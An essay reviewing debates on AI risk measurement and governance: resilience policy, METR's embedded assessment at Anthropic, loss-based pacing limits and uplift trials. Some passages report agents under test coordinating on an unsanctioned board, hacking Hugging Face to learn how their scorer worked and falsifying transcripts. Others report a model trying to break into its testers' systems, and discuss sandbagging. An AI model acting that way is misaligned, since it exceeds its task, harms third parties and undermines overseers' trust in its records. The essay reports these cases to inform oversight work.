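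They also want to track failures in ordinary use. A good example is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That information was in the historical records used for testing, but it came too late to help with a new patient. Measurement in real use exposed the failure, although an independent trial in one hospital, before the others bought the tool, might have done so with less harm.

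For misuse, those who favour tracking real harms prefer to measure the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Suppose attackers take ten days to exploit a newly published software flaw and defenders take 20 to fix it. A new model then cuts these times to five days for attackers and four for defenders. A capability test would show that the model makes attackers twice as fast, but defenders who used to be ten days late are now a day early. Capability tests still matter, because someone has to find out how much the model helps each side. But the outcome also depends on how soon organisations that use the software, such as hospitals, install the fix.

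The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) extends this line of thought by proposing to assess a whole country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI. It argues that the scale of a system's use and its interaction with people and institutions limit what a capability test can predict. Two countries could therefore face quite different risks from the same model.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some harms are hard to measure even after they occur. When a car crashes, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will be more like cars and others more like feeds. Years of monitoring the second kind could fail to produce a result clear enough to act on.

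They sort the measures that would build resilience into four groups:

1. **Society at large:** protect the foundations of democracy, particularly those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. **The capacity to respond:** fund research on risks, require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, hire technical experts into government, cooperate internationally and teach the public about AI.
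3. **Direct defences:** build early warning systems and defences against known risks, encourage defenders to adopt AI, require reports of adverse events, and protect researchers and whistleblowers.
4. **Spreading AI and control over it:** promote competition, including through open model releases, make AI widely available for defence, and have several regulators rather than one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. Someone who fears superintelligence has little reason to oppose adverse event reports or whistleblower protection. The fourth group helps if AI is a normal technology, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously while preparing to change course.

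Changing course is harder than this suggests. Marchant and Stevens list product recalls and kill switches among their resilience tools, but neither works on an open-weight model, so a government that stopped encouraging open releases couldn't take back the earlier ones. This makes encouraging open releases, the most disputed item in Narayanan and Kapoor's programme, also one of the least reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models let more outsiders study AI risks, while closed ones make it easier to monitor use.

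### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson called the "normal technology" essay one of the best things he had read about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build even better ones. He contrasted this with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses.

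Thompson accepted that AI would change the economy slowly, but he was more worried about its dangers than Kapoor and Narayanan were. According to their reply, published through the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argued that AI is abnormal because its risks emerge without warning, even to its developers. He thought this could justify "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling overly dangerous products.

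They begin their reply by separating two arguments that readers tend to merge. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because businesses have to reorganise around it, which criminals don't have to do. Their confidence about misuse rests instead on the offence-defence balance and on what society does to improve that balance, so evidence that offices are adopting AI slowly doesn't support it.

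They then say what makes a government intervention extraordinary. They name three marks, and the more of them a policy has, the stronger the justification it needs:

- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that somebody expects, not harm that anyone has demonstrated.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
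- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

Voluntary testing before release, which they grant can buy defenders time, ranks low on this scale. A gate like Anthropic's has at most the first mark, since the company restricts only itself. A licensing law passed after proper legislative debate would have the first two, and a president who blocked releases by emergency order would add the third. By their own test, "testing before release" covers some policies they would tolerate as well as others they would fight.

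They argue against the stronger versions partly because of the effort required. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspectorate and sometimes military force, and it was helped by a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI and estimate that restrictions would delay general access to a capability by a few months at most. To extend that delay, a government would have to control open-weight models, then access to the companies' own models, and perhaps even what researchers may publish.

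Supporters of this approach also point to earlier panics. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example shows that governments can misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses, but not that they always will. Fears about AI also include its use to start an epidemic, which nobody feared from encryption.

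Software security gives Kapoor and Narayanan a better precedent. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found bugs far faster than unaided people. Defenders benefited most, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers were well ahead for a time in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. They expect another rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Someone who wants access restrictions could reasonably ask for them during that period, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restrictions might help in the short run.

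Both sides expect AI to cause unforeseen harms, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that "AI psychosis", in which chatbots that flatter their users seem to feed delusions, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. They say Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI in 2026 was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. If nobody can foresee the harms, testing for a fixed list of them before release will miss the surprises, which is a fair point against Thompson. But resilience also has trouble if the first surprise is very large, because learning from harm works best when small harms come before big ones.

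### Resilience under a weak government

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have done little to build resilience because it needs many competent people to act at once. The US government would have to pass laws, find money, coordinate its agencies, build warning systems and get information quickly to thousands of local organisations. Decades of added procedures and veto points have made it bad at this. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler, because the executive branch can do it alone, and more satisfying, because the burden falls on the businesses that created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures the rival camps agree on, such as transparency and audits.

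This explanation is also a serious objection to their own strategy. If resilience depends on a government that works well, and the government doesn't, the realistic choice may be between a flawed release gate and very little protection. Marchant and Stevens report that major US regulations often take six to eight years to complete. If withholding a model gains only a few months, a defence that depends on a new regulation will arrive several years late.

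Much of this work doesn't need the federal government. Jackson argues that individuals, firms, infrastructure operators, cities and states can all build resilience, much as they did in civil defence and in preparing for terrorism after 2001. A hospital, for example, can test its backups without waiting for Congress. Firms also have a selfish reason to act, since a company that adopts AI later but avoids expensive accidents may overtake one that rushed.

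The early signs aren't very encouraging. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter reported at least moderate use of AI agents, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming part of the core of US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can put safeguards around it.

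Partial resilience is worth a good deal against ransomware but perhaps rather little against an engineered pandemic, unless it includes vaccines, protective equipment and hospital capacity. If 60 out of 100 hospitals have good backups, those 60 are better off, even if ransomware gangs then turn to the other 40. But if nine out of ten companies that make DNA to order screen their customers, an attacker can look for the tenth, and the resulting epidemic would reach every town, including those that had prepared.

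A weak government also makes pre-release testing and restrictions less effective. A warning from a capability test helps only if hospitals hear of it and have the staff to respond. If defenders don't use the time gained by delaying a release, the delay only postpones the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a country that relied on restrictions would suffer more when they failed, because it would have neglected its other defenses. Weak government is a reason to doubt that resilience will be built in time, but it isn't much of a reason to expect that pre-release testing and restrictions could replace it.

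### A research programme for the "missing quadrant"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit institute to work on these problems, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). The announcement came on 10 November 2026, the day Anthropic declared that it had met its AI-research threshold. They call resilience the most neglected part of the response to AI and want to make it central, with model alignment as one defence among many.

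The "quadrant" comes from a chart that plots how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles that slow it down. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take only the power seriously. People who want to protect existing professions and rules from AI tend to take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. In medicine, for example, they accept that AI may speed up drug discovery and that clinical trials will still take years, and ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

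The institute plans to measure specific benefits and harms of AI in use, study disruption to jobs, and propose ways to strengthen resilience and reform institutions. Yet the first item on its agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which concerns AI's capabilities rather than its effects. Its founders think that most existing tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that AI does much worse on long, messy ones. They intend to test this through CRUX, a project that gives AI agents open-ended work, including AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The founders plan to repeat the exercise regularly with better models to get early warning if the results change.

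## The case for measuring inside the developer before any release

Testing before release and monitoring afterwards both treat public release as the dividing line. In January 2025 METR argued that models can be dangerous well before that point. A model that a company is still using internally could sabotage AI research, copy its weights off the company's computers, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training. A test just before release would come too late to prevent harm done during training or internal use.

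METR compared AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. Society requires those laboratories to take strong precautions long before they have a product, and METR wanted the same for models that might automate AI research or help build advanced bioweapons. METR also objected to companies developing such models in secret, because the public then bears a risk it doesn't know about and hasn't agreed to.

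People can misuse a model before it is released. A thief could copy its weights from a company server, and might get a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Some employees may already have access to such a version.

These risks grow with the gap between the models a company uses and the models it sells. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. Someone who tested only released models would underestimate what Anthropic's staff, or a thief, could do with its best model.

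### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days over three visits.

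On 8 July OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the exercises were impossible because the flaw didn't let anyone break in, which ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended.

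About 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of agents in the thousands.) Many worked together on ways to fool the program that scored the exercises. On 11 July this work turned into an attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

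The agents assumed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way, and they attacked another company partly to get around that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented it.

The attack wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped at once. They also didn't examine how OpenAI discovered or investigated the attack, so their account doesn't show how long the agents went unnoticed. This gap is significant because time to detection is one of the most useful things to know about a company's oversight of its own agents. The outside investigators arrived on 29 July, 18 days after the attack began.

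Hugging Face wasn't the only victim. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI also described earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) list further cases in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. For example, OpenAI agents under test used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository, where they tried to upload malicious software.

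Kapoor and Narayanan also link to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, about agents behaving in unauthorised ways during cyber testing. Whoever runs a dangerous test has to contain the agents, so moving such tests from companies to a government institute wouldn't remove the risk.

These events are awkward for supporters of release gates. The harm came from a capability test, which is meant to tell a company whether it can safely release a model, and it came before the company could have used the result. Capability tests also usually examine one agent at a time. A score for a single agent would not have shown what happened on the message board, where agents reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others.

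Monitoring of released products wouldn't have helped either. The agents weren't customers, so OpenAI had no account to block, and an incident database could list the attack only after someone disclosed it. The attack is a better argument for resilience than for monitoring, because Hugging Face needs the same passwords, patches and intrusion alarms whether the attacker is a criminal or another company's runaway test.

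### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds about

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. In their September 2026 essay, they write that they paid too little attention to the risks of developing and evaluating models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

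This is a substantial concession. Calling an internal test a kind of deployment would save the original claim only by changing what "deployment" means. The term referred to the stage at which hospitals, schools and other users can observe a system and set conditions on its use, and during an internal test only the developer can do that.

Many AI safety researchers saw the July attack as a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents were inclined to do the wrong thing. Many security professionals saw a company that had neglected ordinary precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think both have a point but side mostly with the security professionals. They argue that known methods of control, which limit and monitor what an agent can do whatever its inclinations, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They therefore expect an extra pound spent on control to do more good than one spent on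 alignment.

They don't think control is solved, though, because the methods will have to improve along with the agents. They want investment in new research, in turning existing research into tools companies can use, and in reorganising companies so that staff use the tools. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Liability fits this case unusually well because OpenAI's own records show which agents took part.

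Kapoor and Narayanan also say that many of their distinctive claims have held up. They had expected dangerous behaviour to emerge gradually, and the agents' behaviour did become public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from able to cause serious harm. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was fairly small. This evidence is limited because it includes only the incidents that somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer to deal with specific dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, rather than treat every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe.

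Kapoor and Narayanan now make proposals fairly close to those of people who want to measure risk inside the developer. They no longer assume that a company will use, without being prompted, the control methods it knows about, and someone has to check whether it does.

### Letting outsiders in

A test of a single model can't measure how well a company supervises thousands of agents running on several models. METR (2025) therefore proposed assessing each developer as a whole, at regular intervals, for the risk that people lose control of its AI systems. It planned to use capability tests, evidence of real-world effects, forecasts and information from the companies, and to combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry.

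Measuring risk inside the developer needs much more access than an ordinary test does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders can instead read the unpublished material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants these evaluators to have relevant expertise and to be independent, which rules out owning Anthropic shares. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

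EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Embedded evaluators could measure the oversight of internal agents directly. They might secretly instruct some agents to break the rules, then count how many the company catches and how long it takes. Even if the company catches 90 out of 100, typically after six hours, that may be too slow. Within a few hours of the first message on the board at OpenAI, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages, so a company might need to catch such behaviour in minutes.

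After an incident, investigators need even more access. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations of root causes, in which outsiders can run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changes. Wijk and colleagues had some of this access. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but the transcripts were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had also successfully falsified parts of the transcript, always on a small scale. Evaluators who rely on a company's logs therefore need to know whether the agents can alter them.

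It's also hard for outsiders to stay independent of a company that can refuse to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A legal right of access would relieve evaluators of some of this pressure, because a company couldn't punish a critical report by denying them access.

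### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest assessment so far from inside a developer concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models could move from a manageable system to a dangerous one between two releases. METR (2026) found the evidence on this question weak when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR knew from its own research that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

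METR saw much better evidence in the autumn. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. The assessment was therefore closer to an audit of records than to a capability test.

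METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

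The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. As Bot Mutiny reports, METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
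| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, in which case 1.4 understates its progress. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration is much less impressive.

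Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. METR could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the released ones because it knew when each had become available to most employees. Perhaps the best argument for measuring inside the company is that an outsider who waited for releases would have seen the acceleration later and less clearly.

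METR also guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

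A cruder method is to count code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure and standard economic models to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher could get done. For example, if code counts for a third of what determines research output and everything else stays the same, one common model implies that eight times the code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the research. Kwa assumes that a line of AI-written code is as useful as an older one, which might well be wrong, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The estimate also concerns researchers' output, not the pace of progress.

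In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the public assessment to argue that Anthropic had already crossed its own policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in this assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in the documents for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

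Readers couldn't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

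METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the following year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public therefore can't tell whether METR carefully examined a bottleneck such as a shortage of computing power and ruled it out, or had little evidence either way. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

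The redactions in Anthropic's August risk report are easier to judge because some of the private wording has come out. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the acceleration just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public statement that the factor was less than two was defensible, but it left out how close to two the estimate was. Outsiders would probably not have learned this without METR.

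Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the race more dangerous. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but outsiders still can't repeat the analysis. A second team with the same access could repeat it without publishing the secrets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

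### Training loss as a speed limit

If AI research is accelerating, companies might agree to slow down at certain points until their safety work catches up. They would need a measure to tell them when. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Loss measures how badly it does on text it hasn't seen:

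loss = average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If that probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal for companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike a release gate, the promise would apply while a model was still inside the company.

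Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures for 13 models, which he admitted would give competitors a clearer idea of where the company stood. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) in these figures fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An outsider would have struggled to see this acceleration from released products.

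Loss also has an advantage over training computing power as the basis for a limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who says that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power would miss such progress. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure.

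Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, explains these objections with examples.

Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as solving scientific problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the AECI. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A rule that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

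Kaplan also objects that a company can change the number by adjusting how it trains a model or formats the test. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so one can compare how fast the companies' figures are falling but not the figures themselves.

Finally, a limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds a related problem from Anthropic's response. Companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. When the limit rose, they might then advance in one large jump, which would be harder to monitor than steady progress.

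These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, and Pachocki's proposal did allow for other measurements. oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Several measures together are harder to game than one, but somebody has to decide how to interpret them when they disagree. Embedded evaluators could make the loss figures more comparable by testing every company's models on the same secret text, though this would still miss what the models learn in reinforcement learning.

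## Do capability tests predict harm in the world?

Loss figures and hacking scores describe a model, so using them to predict harm requires arguing that the model has the ability the test is named after, that an attacker could get the model to use it, and that this help would change how the attack turns out. Narayanan and Kapoor are most sceptical about the third claim. Supporters of testing can admit that the argument has gaps and still think it is good enough for deciding which models need stronger safeguards.

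### Where the inference can break

A model that solves 80% of a set of exercises labelled "hacking" may only be good at something narrower, such as exploiting flaws that people have already written about. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The newer flaws may be harder, but even so, the 100% didn't mean that the model could exploit every software flaw.

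A model can also get a high score by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once accidentally gave a model an unsolvable cyber exercise. AISI reports that the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. If it had succeeded, a careless scorer might have recorded a pass on an exercise the model never solved, although the break-in itself would have been more worrying.

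Scores can also be too low. Testers may not find the prompts and tools that bring out everything a model can do, a process called elicitation. Or the model may deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

Even a perfect measurement of the model leaves out the rest of the attack. As a toy example, imagine an attacker who has to work out a plan, obtain restricted materials and then carry out the plan. The chances of success are invented:

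| | Plan | Materials | Execution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| AI helps with the plan | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0018 |
| AI helps with the plan, and suppliers screen buyers better | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| AI helps with everything, and screening stays the same | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.0072 |

A planning test would show an improvement from 50% to 90%, but the chance of a successful attack less than doubles. Better screening more than cancels that increase, without any change to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of case in mind. In the last row, the danger is about seven times what it was without AI, and a government that had relied on the old obstacles would badly underestimate it. Either camp can be right, depending on which steps AI improves.

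If a step succeeds with probability *p*, making it certain multiplies the overall chance by at most 1/*p*. In this example, perfect help with planning could at most double the risk, while perfect help with execution could multiply it by ten and perfect help with materials by 50. Planning is also the easiest of the three to test on a computer, so testers may know most about the step where help would increase the risk least.

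Multiplying these chances works only if each one is the chance of success for people who completed the earlier steps. Someone who needed AI's help to make a plan may well be less skilled in the laboratory than someone who didn't, in which case 0.0018 is too high. But AI might also encourage twice as many people to try, which would double the number of successful attacks even if none of the chances changed.

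### Two trials with beginners

Two studies from February 2026 measured how much AI helps beginners with biology that could be misused, and they seem to contradict each other.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult questions and computer tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, and those who also had AI were right more than 17% of the time. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, beginners with AI beat experts without it.

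In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues at Active Site randomly assigned 153 beginners to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over up to 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted five tasks that together simulated the work of making a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

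The trial had only nine successes, too few to show whether AI helped. The true effect could be anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

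The toy example helps explain how AI could improve one step without visibly improving the outcome. With AI, 69% of people succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55% without it. If nothing else had changed, this would have raised the share who completed every task from 6.6% to about 8.2%, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect. The main obstacles were in other tasks. On one of the harder ones, the models often made mistakes, which beginners struggle to notice.

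The two studies probably differ mainly because Zhang and colleagues marked answers, which an AI model can supply directly, whereas participants in the laboratory study had to do the work by hand. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the beginners who were using them, so some participants would have done better by copying. Both groups in the laboratory study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

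One exception in the computer study supports this explanation. For one long task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and AI made no clear difference (the average score was 0.53 with it and 0.58 without). Perhaps AI had mostly been helping people find what they needed to know. This evidence is weak, though, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of that task's instructions, and some models refused to help.

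The laboratory trial also had the stronger design. In the computer study, six of the eight sets of tasks depended on ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. The other 47 participants mostly did one task each. The difference in accuracy is probably too large for the design to explain fully, but the exact multiple may not hold for other people.

These results are relevant to Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4. In Anthropic's own trial, plans written with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those written without it. Opus 4 was also one of the models available in the laboratory study, where the pooled estimate for all the models was 1.4. The two numbers measure different things, but written plans seem to have overstated what beginners could do in a laboratory in 2025.

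That result may no longer hold. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, because models, tools and people's skill at using them keep improving. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out the following February, so the models it tested were no longer new. A laboratory trial gets closer to real harm than a set of questions does, but it takes so long that its results tend to apply to the previous generation of models.

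### A simulated network with nobody watching

In hacking, an AI model can carry out most of the steps itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest simulated network the institute had built. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for the model to find in earlier simulations, but it left none in Zero Energy.

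Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. Its median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before.

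The conditions matter a great deal. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff and no AI system to respond to an attack.
- AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent updates.
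- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

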